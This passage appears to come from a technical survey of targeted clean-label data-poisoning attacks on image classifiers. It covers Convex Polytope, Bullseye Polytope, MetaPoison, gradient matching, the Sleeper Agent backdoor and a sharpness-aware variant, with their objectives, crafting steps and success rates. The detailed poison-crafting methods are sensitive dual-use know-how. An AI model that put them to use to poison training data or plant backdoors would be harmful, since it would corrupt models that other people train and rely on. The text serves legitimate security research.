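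The surrogates also used dropout while the attacker computed the poisons. At every step, dropout switches off each neuron with some probability $q$ and multiplies the remaining outputs by $1/(1-q)$ to keep their average the same. The attacker therefore optimizes the poisons against a slightly different network each time, without using more memory. The three surrogates of each architecture had dropout probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, while the victims had none. Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss on victim networks for one frog image. Dropout lowered the loss for both attacks, and much more for Convex Polytope. This is weak evidence for the separate effect of dropout, since the plot covers only one target and does not show the success rate.

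Zhu and colleagues then varied how much training data the surrogates and victims shared, using 12 surrogates from four architectures. Some poisons still transferred when surrogates and victims had no training images in common. The poisons worked better on large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than on SENet18 and MobileNetV2. The researchers thought this was probably because large networks overfit more.

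### Bullseye Polytope

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, put Convex Polytope's average advantage over feature collision at 20 percentage points, but they noticed a flaw in it. Its loss reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so nothing draws the target further in. The target tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference in the victim's features can put it outside. Their attack sets every weight to $1/k$ and optimizes only the poisons:

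$$\min_{\{p_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_i(x^t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(x^t)\|^2},\qquad \|p_j-b_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Zhu and colleagues had written that fixing the weights at $1/k$ turns their objective into feature collision. This is a mistake, as Aghakhani and colleagues point out, because it gives the Bullseye objective. With $\bar z$ as the mean of the poisons' features, the two are related by

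$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z_j-z_t\|^2=k\,\|\bar z-z_t\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|z_j-\bar z\|^2.$$

Feature collision minimizes the left-hand side, so it also penalizes distance between the poisons. Bullseye Polytope minimizes only the first term on the right. The table gives all three losses for a target at $(0,0)$ and one surrogate, without normalization or constant factors.

| Features of the two poisons | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
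|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ and $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-1,0.5)$ and $(3,-1.5)$ | 12.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

In the bottom row, the target is on the segment but three times as far from one poison as from the other. If the victim's features moved the nearer poison 1.2 units along the segment towards the target, the target would fall outside the segment. In the middle row, the target is at the centre, so either poison could move 2.2 units towards it before this happened.

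Convex Polytope also starts with equal weights, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that they became uneven from the beginning, with more weight on the poisons closest to the target. They measured evenness by the entropy of the weights, $H=-\sum_jc_j\log_2c_j$, which for five poisons is at most $\log_2 5\approx2.32$. With Convex Polytope, the entropy settled at about 1.70 on average, equivalent to equal weights on just over three poisons.

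Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights, all uneven, to check whether Bullseye Polytope did better merely because fixed weights are easier to optimize. Sets that were closer to even (higher entropy) generally had higher success rates, especially against unknown architectures. This supports their explanation that the central position itself helps.

Averaging is another reason to expect even weights to help. Suppose the victim's features displace each poison by an independent random vector with mean zero and mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The mean squared displacement of the poisons' weighted average is then $\sigma^2\sum_jc_j^2$. This is $\sigma^2$ if one poison has all the weight and $\sigma^2/5$ if five poisons share it equally. Real displacements are unlikely to be fully independent, so the benefit is probably smaller.

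Aghakhani and colleagues also argue from theory that an attacker loses little by controlling only an average of the poisons' features. Training shuffles the images, so the victim network's output should depend on the set of poisons and not on their order. A theorem from work on "deep sets" shows that any such function depends on the poisons only through an average $\frac1k\sum_j\psi(p_j)$, for some feature map $\psi$. They concede, however, that $\psi$ may not be the surrogates' feature map, so the theorem does not show that the average of the surrogates' features is the right one to control.

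### Gains in success and speed

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated Zhu and colleagues' test with the same frogs, ships and 18 surrogates. Dropout made the Bullseye loss fluctuate strongly, so they added versions that average each poison's features over three or five random dropout draws per step. With a frozen feature extractor, these versions succeeded 7.4 and 8.4 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope. Both figures are averages over the whole optimization, so they partly reflect Bullseye Polytope's faster convergence.

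The difference in speed was much larger. On the same type of graphics card, 4,000 steps took 1,002 minutes with Convex Polytope, 47 minutes with plain Bullseye Polytope and 88 minutes with Bullseye Polytope using three dropout draws. Convex Polytope spent most of its time searching for weights. With ten poisons and 800 steps, it took 603 minutes and succeeded 51% of the time, while Bullseye Polytope took 7 minutes and succeeded 58% of the time. On newer hardware, Xu and colleagues needed 40 seconds per attack for feature collision, 100 seconds for Bullseye Polytope and over an hour for Convex Polytope. They left Convex Polytope out of their experiments because it was so slow.

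Centring the target did not make up for surrogates and victims having no training images in common. Bullseye Polytope's success rate was up to 9.3 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's when the surrogates shared half of their training images with the victims' feature extractors, but both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time when they shared none. Both attacks also need many surrogates. With only one, Bullseye Polytope succeeded less than 10% of the time against unknown architectures on CIFAR-10.

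Part of Bullseye Polytope's advantage over feature collision is unrelated to transfer. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 against victims with a frozen feature extractor that the attacker knew, running 20 trials per setting. At perturbation bounds of 8, 16 and 22, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and feature collision in 15–35%. Feature collision's perfect score on dogs and fish was therefore not typical, even for known networks.

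Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks usually failed because the victim's fine-tuning data included clean frogs close to the target in the victim's features. These frogs kept the target in its own class, and sometimes the victim classified a few of the poisons as frogs too. On average, victims gave only 84% of the poisons their correct label, "ship", so they often failed to meet the requirement of fitting every poison. Adding poisons barely lowered the Bullseye loss but raised the success rate from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five and 58% with ten. With five poisons, the success rate rose from 4.5% when pixel changes were bounded at about 2.6 to 33% at about 8 and 40% at about 13, but changed little beyond that.

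Both papers chose frogs and ships for their main tests. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried all 90 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, with five targets per pair and eight victims per target. The average success rate was 41%, compared with 47% for the 50 frogs. The attack worked only 16% of the time when the attacker wanted the label "airplane". Frog to ship was the easiest pair, with 35 successes in 40 runs, but those runs used only five of the 50 frogs. The rate for all 50 was much lower, so five targets are too few to rank the pairs reliably.

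### When the victim retrains every layer

In end-to-end fine-tuning, the features change as the victim learns from the poisons, so the proposition no longer gives a guarantee. Zhu and colleagues found that Convex Polytope almost never worked in this setting if they applied it only to the last layer's features. Including the victim's architecture among the surrogates did not help. No attack on ResNet50 succeeded, even though the surrogates included that architecture. The easiest victim was ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues suspected that networks that generalize well can learn to tell the target from the poisons, and that ResNet18 is worse at this.

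Their solution was to surround the target at several depths of the network. They divided each surrogate into $n$ blocks and minimized

$$\sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{l,j}^{(i)}\,\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2},$$

where $\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}$ is surrogate $i$ up to the end of block $l$, with separate weights for each block. Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. Features from earlier layers separate the classes less well, so the target is more likely to stray from its own class. Cutting the surrogates at different depths also gives the attacker a more varied collection of networks.

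With 12 surrogates from four architectures, the success rate rose above 60% against every victim that shared one of these architectures. GoogLeNet, which was not among the surrogates this time, remained very difficult to attack. Zhu and colleagues plausibly blamed its unusual design but did not test this explanation separately.

People who tried to reproduce these results before January 2020 may have had trouble because the public code did not pass the end-to-end setting to the function that makes the poisons. Anyone who ran that version presumably got poisons computed only for the last layer. Zhu, Huang and colleagues corrected the code that month.

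Aghakhani and colleagues applied the Bullseye objective to several layers in the same way. Averaged over eight victims, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of multi-layer Convex Polytope, and 27 points higher with three dropout draws. These two versions of Bullseye took 15 and 98 minutes respectively, compared with 1,180 for Convex Polytope. To save time, the researchers stopped all attacks after 1,500 steps, which may have favoured the method that converges faster. Neither method transferred to GoogLeNet. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks nearly always failed against victims trained from scratch, for which they were not designed.

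### Several photographs of one object

An attacker may know which object the victim will classify but not the exact picture. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's features with the average features of $N$ photographs of the same object, $\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi(x^t_n)$, and kept the number of poisons at five. They used photographs of cars taken from all sides, every three to four degrees, and tried to get the victims to label the cars "frog". They kept only the 14 cars that the networks recognized more than 90% of the time without poisoning.

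With five photographs, the success rate on other views of the same car was almost 50% when the extractor was frozen, over 16 points higher than with one photograph. When the victims retrained all layers, using five photographs instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points. Placing the average of the photographs' features at the centre of the polytope does not guarantee that each view lies inside it, so the gain shows that views of one car were often close enough in feature space for the same poisons to work on many of them.

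## How can a poison work on a network trained from a new random start?

Attacks on a victim that trains from scratch try to influence its training steps. Each time the victim trains on a poison, its weights should shift slightly towards giving the target the wrong label. The attacker can't surround the target in a finished feature extractor, because the victim's features form while it learns from the poisons. The attacker also has to make the poisons before the victim trains, so it uses other networks as stand-ins. MetaPoison uses 24 networks at different stages of training, gradient matching uses one trained network, and the sharpness-aware attack uses a slightly worsened version of a trained network.

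### MetaPoison looks two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues wanted to know how a change to the poisons now would affect the target's label a few training steps later. From weights $\theta_0$, they take two ordinary training steps on the poisoned data and then improve the poisons:

$$\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j-\alpha\,G(\theta_j,\Delta)\quad\text{for }j=0\text{ and }j=1,$$

$$\Delta\;\leftarrow\;\Delta-\beta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

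Here $\Delta$ is the change to the poisons, $G$ is the gradient of the training loss on clean and poisoned images together, $\alpha$ is the step size of training and $\beta$ is the attacker's step size. The weights $\theta_2$ depend on the poisons through both training steps, so the last gradient must pass back through both. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls below zero when the network gives the target the label the attacker wants.

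The full method repeats this on many surrogates:

1. Train 24 surrogates on clean data from separate random starts and stop each at a different epoch, from 0 to 23.
2. Copy each surrogate's weights, take two look-ahead steps on data that include the poisons, and record the attacker's loss.
3. Average the 24 losses, change the poisons' pixels to lower the average, and cut back any change that exceeds the bounds.
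4. Throw away the copies and train each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Give any surrogate that has passed the last epoch new random weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 sixty times.

The look-ahead steps use small batches, and the researchers repeat them until they have covered every image in the dataset. The staggered epochs force the poisons to work both early and late in training. The new random weights keep the poisons from fitting 24 particular starting points.

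Huang and colleagues give three reasons for looking only two steps ahead when training takes about 100,000. First, they cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the calculation short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept. Second, numerical errors build up over a long look-ahead. Third, a poison optimized with the exact gradient for one random start would fit that start too closely to transfer well to others. In their tests, one step was too short, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. The results showed no sign of overfitting up to twelve steps, at least with 24 surrogates to average over.

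Later work suggests that poisons made with long look-aheads can generalize to new random starts if the start keeps changing while the poisons are optimized. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new network from random weights on reshuffled data for each update of their poisons, and computed the exact gradient through the whole run. Their attacker could rewrite 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, including the labels, to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The same poisons also lowered the accuracy of a network with standard training, without the changes that smooth the gradients, from 92.8% to 82.6%. Most of the damage therefore carried over to a training procedure the attacker had not used, although it is much easier to do damage with unrestricted images than with subtly altered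 images of dogs.

### What MetaPoison's parts contribute

Each poison takes part in 5,760 forward and backward passes, which is two look-ahead steps, times two for passing gradients back through them, times 60 rounds, times 24 surrogates. This count leaves out the training of the surrogates. The feature collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues needed 12,000 passes. Computing 500 poisons for a small six-layer network took about six hours on one graphics card. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the total computation was equivalent to roughly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, more than 200 times as many as they used to train their own victim networks.

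The ensemble is essential to the method. Poisons computed with one surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Re-initialization matters less. When the surrogates kept their original starting weights, the success rate was 51% over 100 victim runs, compared with 60% for the full method. That difference could easily be chance with so few runs, although Huang and colleagues call it significant.

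The attacker cannot tell from the surrogates how well the poisons will work. In a test with 5,000 poisoned frogs and a target airplane, the average loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then stayed there. It never went below zero, so two steps of training on the poisons were not enough to change the airplane's label. But victims trained in full on these poisons misclassified the airplane, because many small effects added up over thousands of steps. The poisons also kept improving for up to 200 rounds, long after the loss had stopped falling.

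### MetaPoison's results on new networks

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on three architectures and two pairs of classes, using poisoned dog images to target a bird and poisoned frog images to target an airplane. With 1% of the training set poisoned, between 40% and 90% of victim networks trained from scratch mislabeled the target, and a ResNet20 labeled the bird a dog in 72% of runs. Success fell most steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%. The attack still sometimes worked at 0.01%, which is five images, and one altered dog image was occasionally enough against the ResNet20. Poisons made by feature collision failed at every share tested.

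The small budgets make the attack look easier than it was. The researchers drew the poisons from larger sets of 5,000, which made them more effective. Their victim networks also trained without augmentation, and the ResNet20s reached only about 80% accuracy on other test images, compared with 92% for Geiping and colleagues' ResNet-18s, which trained with augmentation.

To see when the target's classification changes, Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20s at each of three budgets (0%, 0.5% and 5% poisons) and tracked the attacker's loss for one bird image. The loss started at about the same value in all the networks. It rose well above zero in the unpoisoned networks and fell mostly below zero in those with 5% poisons. With 0.5% poisons it hovered around zero, so the bird's label depended on chance. Accuracy on other images followed the same course in all three groups.

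The features of one successfully poisoned network suggest how the poisons did this. In the early layers, the poisoned dog images lay among the birds. They joined the other dogs only in the last layer, along with the target bird. During training, the target drifted steadily from the birds to the dogs. MetaPoison's objective does not include features, but optimizing it still produced something like the resemblance between poisons and target that feature collision tries to impose.

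Poisons can also work by means other than making images with the desired label resemble the target. In another test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training set, spread evenly over all ten classes, and got a target bird classified as whichever class they chose in 40–50% of runs. They also altered birds, with the same 10% budget, to make a victim assign a target bird to any wrong class. This worked in all 20 runs.

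### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that does not need dozens of surrogates. They began with the attack that the clean-label rule forbids, training on the bird with the label "dog". Each training step on it would move the weights against the gradient

$$g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Correctly labelled poisons could have the same effect if their own gradients added up to this one. Exact equality throughout training is out of reach, because the lengths of gradients vary enormously between stages of training. The attack therefore matches only the direction and minimizes

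$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle g_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\,g_P(\Delta,\theta)\big\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\;\|g_P(\Delta,\theta)\|},\qquad g_P(\Delta,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The gradients are taken with respect to the weights of all layers, whereas feature collision uses only the output of the last feature layer.

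The computation has four steps:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data, keep its weights fixed at $\theta^*$, and compute $g_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)$.
2. Pick $P$ training images of the class $y^{\text{adv}}$ and add random changes within the bound $\varepsilon$.
3. Randomly crop, shift and flip the poisons, compute $\mathcal{B}$, change every pixel in the direction that lowers it, and cut back changes that exceed $\varepsilon$. Do this 250 times.
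4. Start again from new random changes until there are eight sets of poisons, and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The method needs little computation because the surrogate's weights never change and the gradient calculation involves only the poisons, a small part of the dataset. On ImageNet, making the poisons took less than four hours of graphics card time. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 days.

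On a ResNet-18, the success rate was 91% when the researchers compared the gradients by their cosine, which ignores length, and 61% when they minimized the ordinary distance between them. The ordinary distance worked better on versions of the network with less than a quarter of the usual width. Stopping after 50 steps instead of 250 lowered the success rate to 40%.

### Why aligned gradients should change the label

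Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about gradient descent. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the victim's training loss, $\alpha_k$ for the size of training step $k$, and $\gamma_k$ for the angle between $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ at that step. Suppose the gradient of the attacker's loss cannot change faster than at some rate $C$. One training step then leads to

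$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k+1})\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^{k})-\alpha_k\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2\,C\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2.$$

The middle term is what the attacker gains from the alignment, and the last term allows for the loss curving upwards along the way. The gain is larger, and the attacker's loss falls, whenever

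$$\alpha_k C<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|}.$$

The main text of *Witches' Brew* prints this fraction upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it correct. Training the victim to lower only its own loss therefore also lowers the attacker's loss, provided that the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart and the steps are short enough.

According to the second half of the proposition, if $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above some positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the attacker's loss tends to zero. This also requires that the steps not shrink too fast, but the proposition limits only how large they may be. If they shrink fast enough, the weights can converge to a point where the gradient is not zero. Even if the gradient does tend to zero, the loss may remain too high to change the target's label, so the proposition explains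 why the attack can work but does not guarantee success. It also assumes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, without small batches or momentum.

### Does the alignment last?

The strongest assumption is that the gradients remain aligned throughout training. The attacker aligns them only at $\theta^*$, the weights of a network that is already trained. The victim's network starts from different weights and may never come near $\theta^*$. If the perturbation were unbounded, the poison could be identical to the target, and their gradients would be aligned at all weights. With a bound of 8 or 16, the objective doesn't ensure that they are aligned at weights other than $\theta^*$.

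There is a second difference between what the attacker optimizes and what the proposition requires. The attacker aligns the gradient of the poisons alone, but $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ in the proposition covers the clean images too. Let $a$ be the average component of the clean images' gradients along $g_{\text{adv}}$, and $b$ that of the poisons. With 1% poisons, the training gradient has a positive component only if

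$$0.99\,a+0.01\,b>0.$$

Training on clean bird images pushes the network towards classifying the target as a bird, so $a$ is normally negative. In that case, $b$ must be more than 99 times as large as $|a|$, which is feasible only where the clean images' pushes are small or largely cancel out.

Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment in one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18 during training. For every epoch, they averaged the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of each batch, clean images included. Both averages started positive, but the clean network's then turned negative while the poisoned network's stayed positive to the end. The alignment therefore extended well beyond $\theta^*$ and outweighed the effect of the clean images. These epoch averages do not show that every step helped the attacker. With 1% poisons and batches of 128 images, more than a quarter of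 the batches contain no poison.

In a related attack, poisons that were better aligned with the attacker's gradient also had more success. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching to plant a backdoor whose trigger, a small patch, appears nowhere in the training data. The paper compared the poisons' alignment at each epoch in a clean network and in networks trained on two versions of the poisons. The improved version was much better aligned during the victim's training than the basic version, and its success rate was 85%, compared with 34%.

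One of the improvements addresses the weakness of a fixed $\theta^*$. Souri and colleagues suspected that the poisons overfit to a surrogate that had seen only clean data, whereas the victim trains on the poisons. They paused the computation at regular intervals, retrained the surrogate on the current poisons, and continued with its new weights. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16 and a victim of the same architecture, the success rate rose from 63% without retraining to 71% with two rounds and 85% with four, but eight rounds added only one more point. On ImageNet, two rounds raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

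Retraining a surrogate on the poisons seems to help beyond giving the attacker new sets of weights. Four surrogates trained on clean data from different random starts reached 75%, less than one surrogate retrained four times, although the standard errors of four to six points leave some doubt. Four surrogates with four rounds of retraining reached 88%.

The other improvement was to poison the images with the longest gradients instead of randomly chosen ones. This raised the success rate from 34% to 63% before any retraining. The gain fits the inequality above, because the cosine ignores length, but the poisons need a large $b$ to outweigh 99 times as many clean images.

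### Gradient matching against the other objectives

To compare objectives fairly, Geiping and colleagues changed only the loss in their own procedure, which used one surrogate and random augmentations. They also ran the full MetaPoison method with its 24 surrogates. They trained every victim network from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Method | ResNet-18, bound 16 | Six-layer network, bound 32 |
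|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope loss | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature collision loss | 1.25% | 52.5% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% (bound 16) |

On the ResNet-18, controlling the surrogate's features was almost useless, even though the attacker had 500 poisons and knew the architecture. The same losses worked fairly well on the six-layer network. That network is shallower, but the bound was also twice as large, so either could explain the difference. MetaPoison was at some disadvantage because its designers had tuned it for a bound of 8 combined with a colour shift. On the small network it did worse at 32 than at 16, so the researchers reported the result for 16.

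He and colleagues later reported success rates of 3.7% for Bullseye Polytope, 1.3% for feature collision and 42.5% for MetaPoison in the same ResNet-18 setting. These are so close to the earlier values that they may not come from an independent repetition. Their figure for gradient matching, 73%, is lower than the earlier one. They attribute this to training their victim networks for 160 epochs, while Geiping and colleagues trained theirs for 40.

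In at least one setting, a new random start did not stop poisons from working. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to compute poisons with a bound of 16 on one ResNet-18, and the poisons succeeded on all 80 freshly initialized ResNet-18s when neither surrogate nor victim used augmentation. MetaPoison failed when it had only one surrogate, but the two results are hard to compare because it used half the bound and a different network. The difference may also arise because gradient matching uses a trained network, whose features have settled, while a lone MetaPoison surrogate is at some arbitrary stage of training. For gradient matching, training the surrogate for 20 epochs was enough at a bound of 16, but at a bound of 8 the success rate kept rising with longer training.

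### ImageNet from scratch

Gradient matching needs only one trained network, which an attacker can download. Geiping and colleagues used public ImageNet models as surrogates, then trained victims of the same architecture from random weights on the poisoned dataset. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and a bound of 8, a ResNet-18 gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues also tried poisoning 0.1% and 0.01% of the images, and tested four other architectures (VGG16, MobileNetV2, ResNet34 and ResNet50) with 0.1% poisoned and a bound of 16. They were the first to make targeted poisons work on the full ImageNet against networks trained from scratch.

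The evidence on ImageNet is weaker than on CIFAR-10 because there were ten targets and only one victim for each instead of eight, so a rate of 80% means eight successes. The poisons also make up a larger share of their class. They all come from the class that the attacker wants the victim to predict. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up about 0.1% of the images, so a budget of 0.05% covers about half of that class. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% covers only a tenth of a class.

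The attack did not depend on the victim using every poison. It worked in all five runs when the victim trained on a random half of the poisoned dataset, and in three of five when the victim kept only 30%. When the surrogate had also trained on a random subset of the data, the attack worked in four of five runs with half the data and three of five with 30%. Five runs per setting are too few to measure how much the success rate falls, but they show that the attack does not need exact knowledge of the training set.

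### What restarts can and cannot repair

The loss $\mathcal{B}$ has many local minima, and a run that starts from unlucky random changes may end in a poor one. To protect against this, the attacker restarts the optimization several times and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest loss on the surrogate. Restarts lower $\hat J$, the loss on the surrogates, but they provide no new information about $J$, the average loss over victims, because every restart uses the same surrogate. The selected set can even have the lowest loss because it fits that surrogate's quirks especially well.

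When Geiping and colleagues varied the number of restarts and surrogates on CIFAR-10, more restarts improved the success rate on new victims even with a single surrogate. Restarts would have helped little if overfitting to the surrogate were the only problem, so some of the failures must have come from poor optimization. The drop to 40% after only 50 steps also suggests this. A low loss on the surrogate is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of success on victims that share its architecture.

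They also found that attackers with more surrogates benefited from more restarts, plausibly because a poison that must work on several networks is harder to optimize, so a single attempt is more likely to produce a weak poison. They describe the gain from ensembles as modest but stable, and chose restarts for ImageNet because training more surrogates there would have taken too much compute.

Restarts would probably help MetaPoison less. Its six separately computed sets of poisoned dogs were almost equally effective, so choosing the best one would gain little. Its surrogate loss also stops falling while the poisons are still improving, so the loss may not show which set is best. An attacker with enough computing power might instead train a few new networks on each set and keep the set that works best on these networks, which had no part in the optimization.

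### The worst network nearby

The attacks so far aim for success on average or on one typical network. He and colleagues would ideally improve the poisons for the worst case in $\Theta_p$, the set of weights that fit the poisoned data:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta_p}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta).$$

Poisons that succeed there would succeed on every network in the set. Nobody can search the whole set, so the researchers search only a small ball around one trained network $\theta^*$:

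$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v)\quad\text{such that}\quad\theta^*\in\arg\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta;\text{poisoned data}).$$

This idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Networks in such flat regions tend to do better on new data.

The inner maximum has a simple approximation. Over a short distance the loss is almost linear, so the worst displacement of length $\rho$ points straight up its gradient:

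$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|}.$$

The published formula multiplies by the gradient's length when it should divide by it, which would make the displacement the wrong size. The attacker then runs gradient matching as before, except that the poisons' gradient at $\theta^*$ has to match the target's gradient at the displaced weights, $\theta^*+\hat v$. At those weights, the network is further from giving the target the wrong label, so the attacker optimizes the poisons for a somewhat harder case.

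The extra work is small in a targeted attack because the surrogate and the target stay the same, so the attacker computes $\hat v$ only once. However, this practical version uses a surrogate trained on clean data, while the surrogate in the objective above is trained on the poisons. Only the backdoor version retrains the surrogate while crafting the poisons, as Souri and colleagues do.

### Results of the sharpness-aware attack

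He et al. computed poisons on a ResNet-18 and trained new victims for 160 epochs. They ran 50 trials per setting, each with ten random combinations of target and poisons. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in 100 classes. The table gives success rates in per cent for ResNet-18 victims.

| Bound and budget | CIFAR-10: gradient matching | CIFAR-10: sharpness-aware | CIFAR-100: gradient matching | CIFAR-100: sharpness-aware |
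|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 1% | 72.9 | 80.1 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| 16, 0.2% | 63.4 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 74.9 |
| 8, 1% | 35.4 | 48.4 | 62.1 | 86.8 |
| 8, 0.2% | 26.8 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 52.6 |
| 4, 1% | 10.3 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 31.6 |
| 4, 0.2% | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

The sharpness-aware version did better in every setting. Most differences were larger than the standard errors of about two to four points, and the biggest were on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the success rate with 1% poisons rose from 63% to 71% at a perturbation bound of 16 and from 44% to 56% at a bound of 8. The bound mattered far more than the method. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons, reducing it from 16 to 8 lowered the success rate of both attacks by at least 30 points.

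The researchers then changed how the victims trained, keeping the bound at 16 and the budget at 1% on CIFAR-10. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. ViT is a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different from the others, and it was the only victim that started from pre-trained weights.

| Victim | Gradient matching | Sharpness-aware | Difference |
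|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, usual training | 73.1 | 80.1 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-18, Adam optimizer | 80.2 | 85.4 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-18, cutout | 82.4 | 90.3 | 7.9 |
| ResNet-18, mixup | 58.4 | 65.5 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-18, sharpness-aware training | 74.3 | 80.7 | 6.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5 | 75.2 | 6.7 |
| VGG11 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| ViT | 36.2 | 41.5 | 5.3 |

The same change also strengthened other kinds of poison. The success rate of Sleeper Agent's backdoor on CIFAR-10 rose from 91% to 98% against ResNet-18 victims at a bound of 16, and from 32% to 49% at a bound of 8. When poisons made with a ResNet-18 were used against other networks, the success rate rose from 30% to 38% on MobileNetV2 and from 32% to 37% on VGG11. The researchers also tried an attack that alters a dataset's images to make the whole dataset useless for training. Altering every image cut the victim's accuracy to 11%, compared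 with 21% without the sharpness-aware step and 10% for guessing. With half the images altered, accuracy was still 90%.

### Why should neighbouring weights represent a distant victim?

In their main tests, He and colleagues used a radius $\rho$ of 0.05. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a displacement of that length, spread evenly, would change each weight by only 0.000015. Victims trained from a new random start end up much further away, outside that radius. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, changing a single initial weight was enough to reach a different minimum.

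Such a search can miss networks that ignore the pixel the poison changes, as the four-pixel example shows. Surrogate A computes $x_1+10x_2$, and raising $x_2$ by 0.1 makes the dog's feature equal the bird's. If the attacker shifts A's weights by at most 0.05 in total, the two features differ by at most about 0.05, so the poison appears reliable. Victim B computes $x_1+10x_3$, so it ignores $x_2$ and the features differ by 1. B's weights are a distance of about 14 from A's, far outside the range searched.

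Networks with very different weights can still behave alike. For example, reordering a network's neurons can change its weights greatly without changing its outputs. A victim whose weights are far from the surrogate's might therefore respond to the poisons much as a network close to the surrogate would. It is also possible that a poison that fails after a tiny change to the surrogate depends on a coincidence that no other network shares. Avoiding such poisons would then help against any victim, even if the search cannot predict the victim's final weights. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not test them directly.

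The success rates on other architectures fit the second idea better. The method's advantage stayed between about five and eight points, but it should have grown as the victim became less like the surrogate if the method prepared poisons for unfamiliar victims. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a VGG11 lowered the success rate of gradient matching by 30 points and that of the sharpness-aware attack by 33. The poisons became stronger in general, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar victims remained. He and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not explicitly cover other architectures, and they rely on the measured improvement instead.

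The sharpness-aware attack still worked better with more networks. Using eight surrogates instead of one raised its success rate from 80% to 87% and its computing time from 157 to 1,563 seconds. Eight re-initializations had nearly the same effect, at 86% and 1,380 seconds. The attacker cannot get this variety by widening the search around a single surrogate. Success peaked at 82% with a search radius of 0.1 and fell to 69% at 0.5, which is lower than gradient matching achieved without displacing the weights. At that distance, the linear approximation is less reliable, and the displaced weights may no longer fit the training data.

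## What do the victim's augmentation and training schedule do to a poison?

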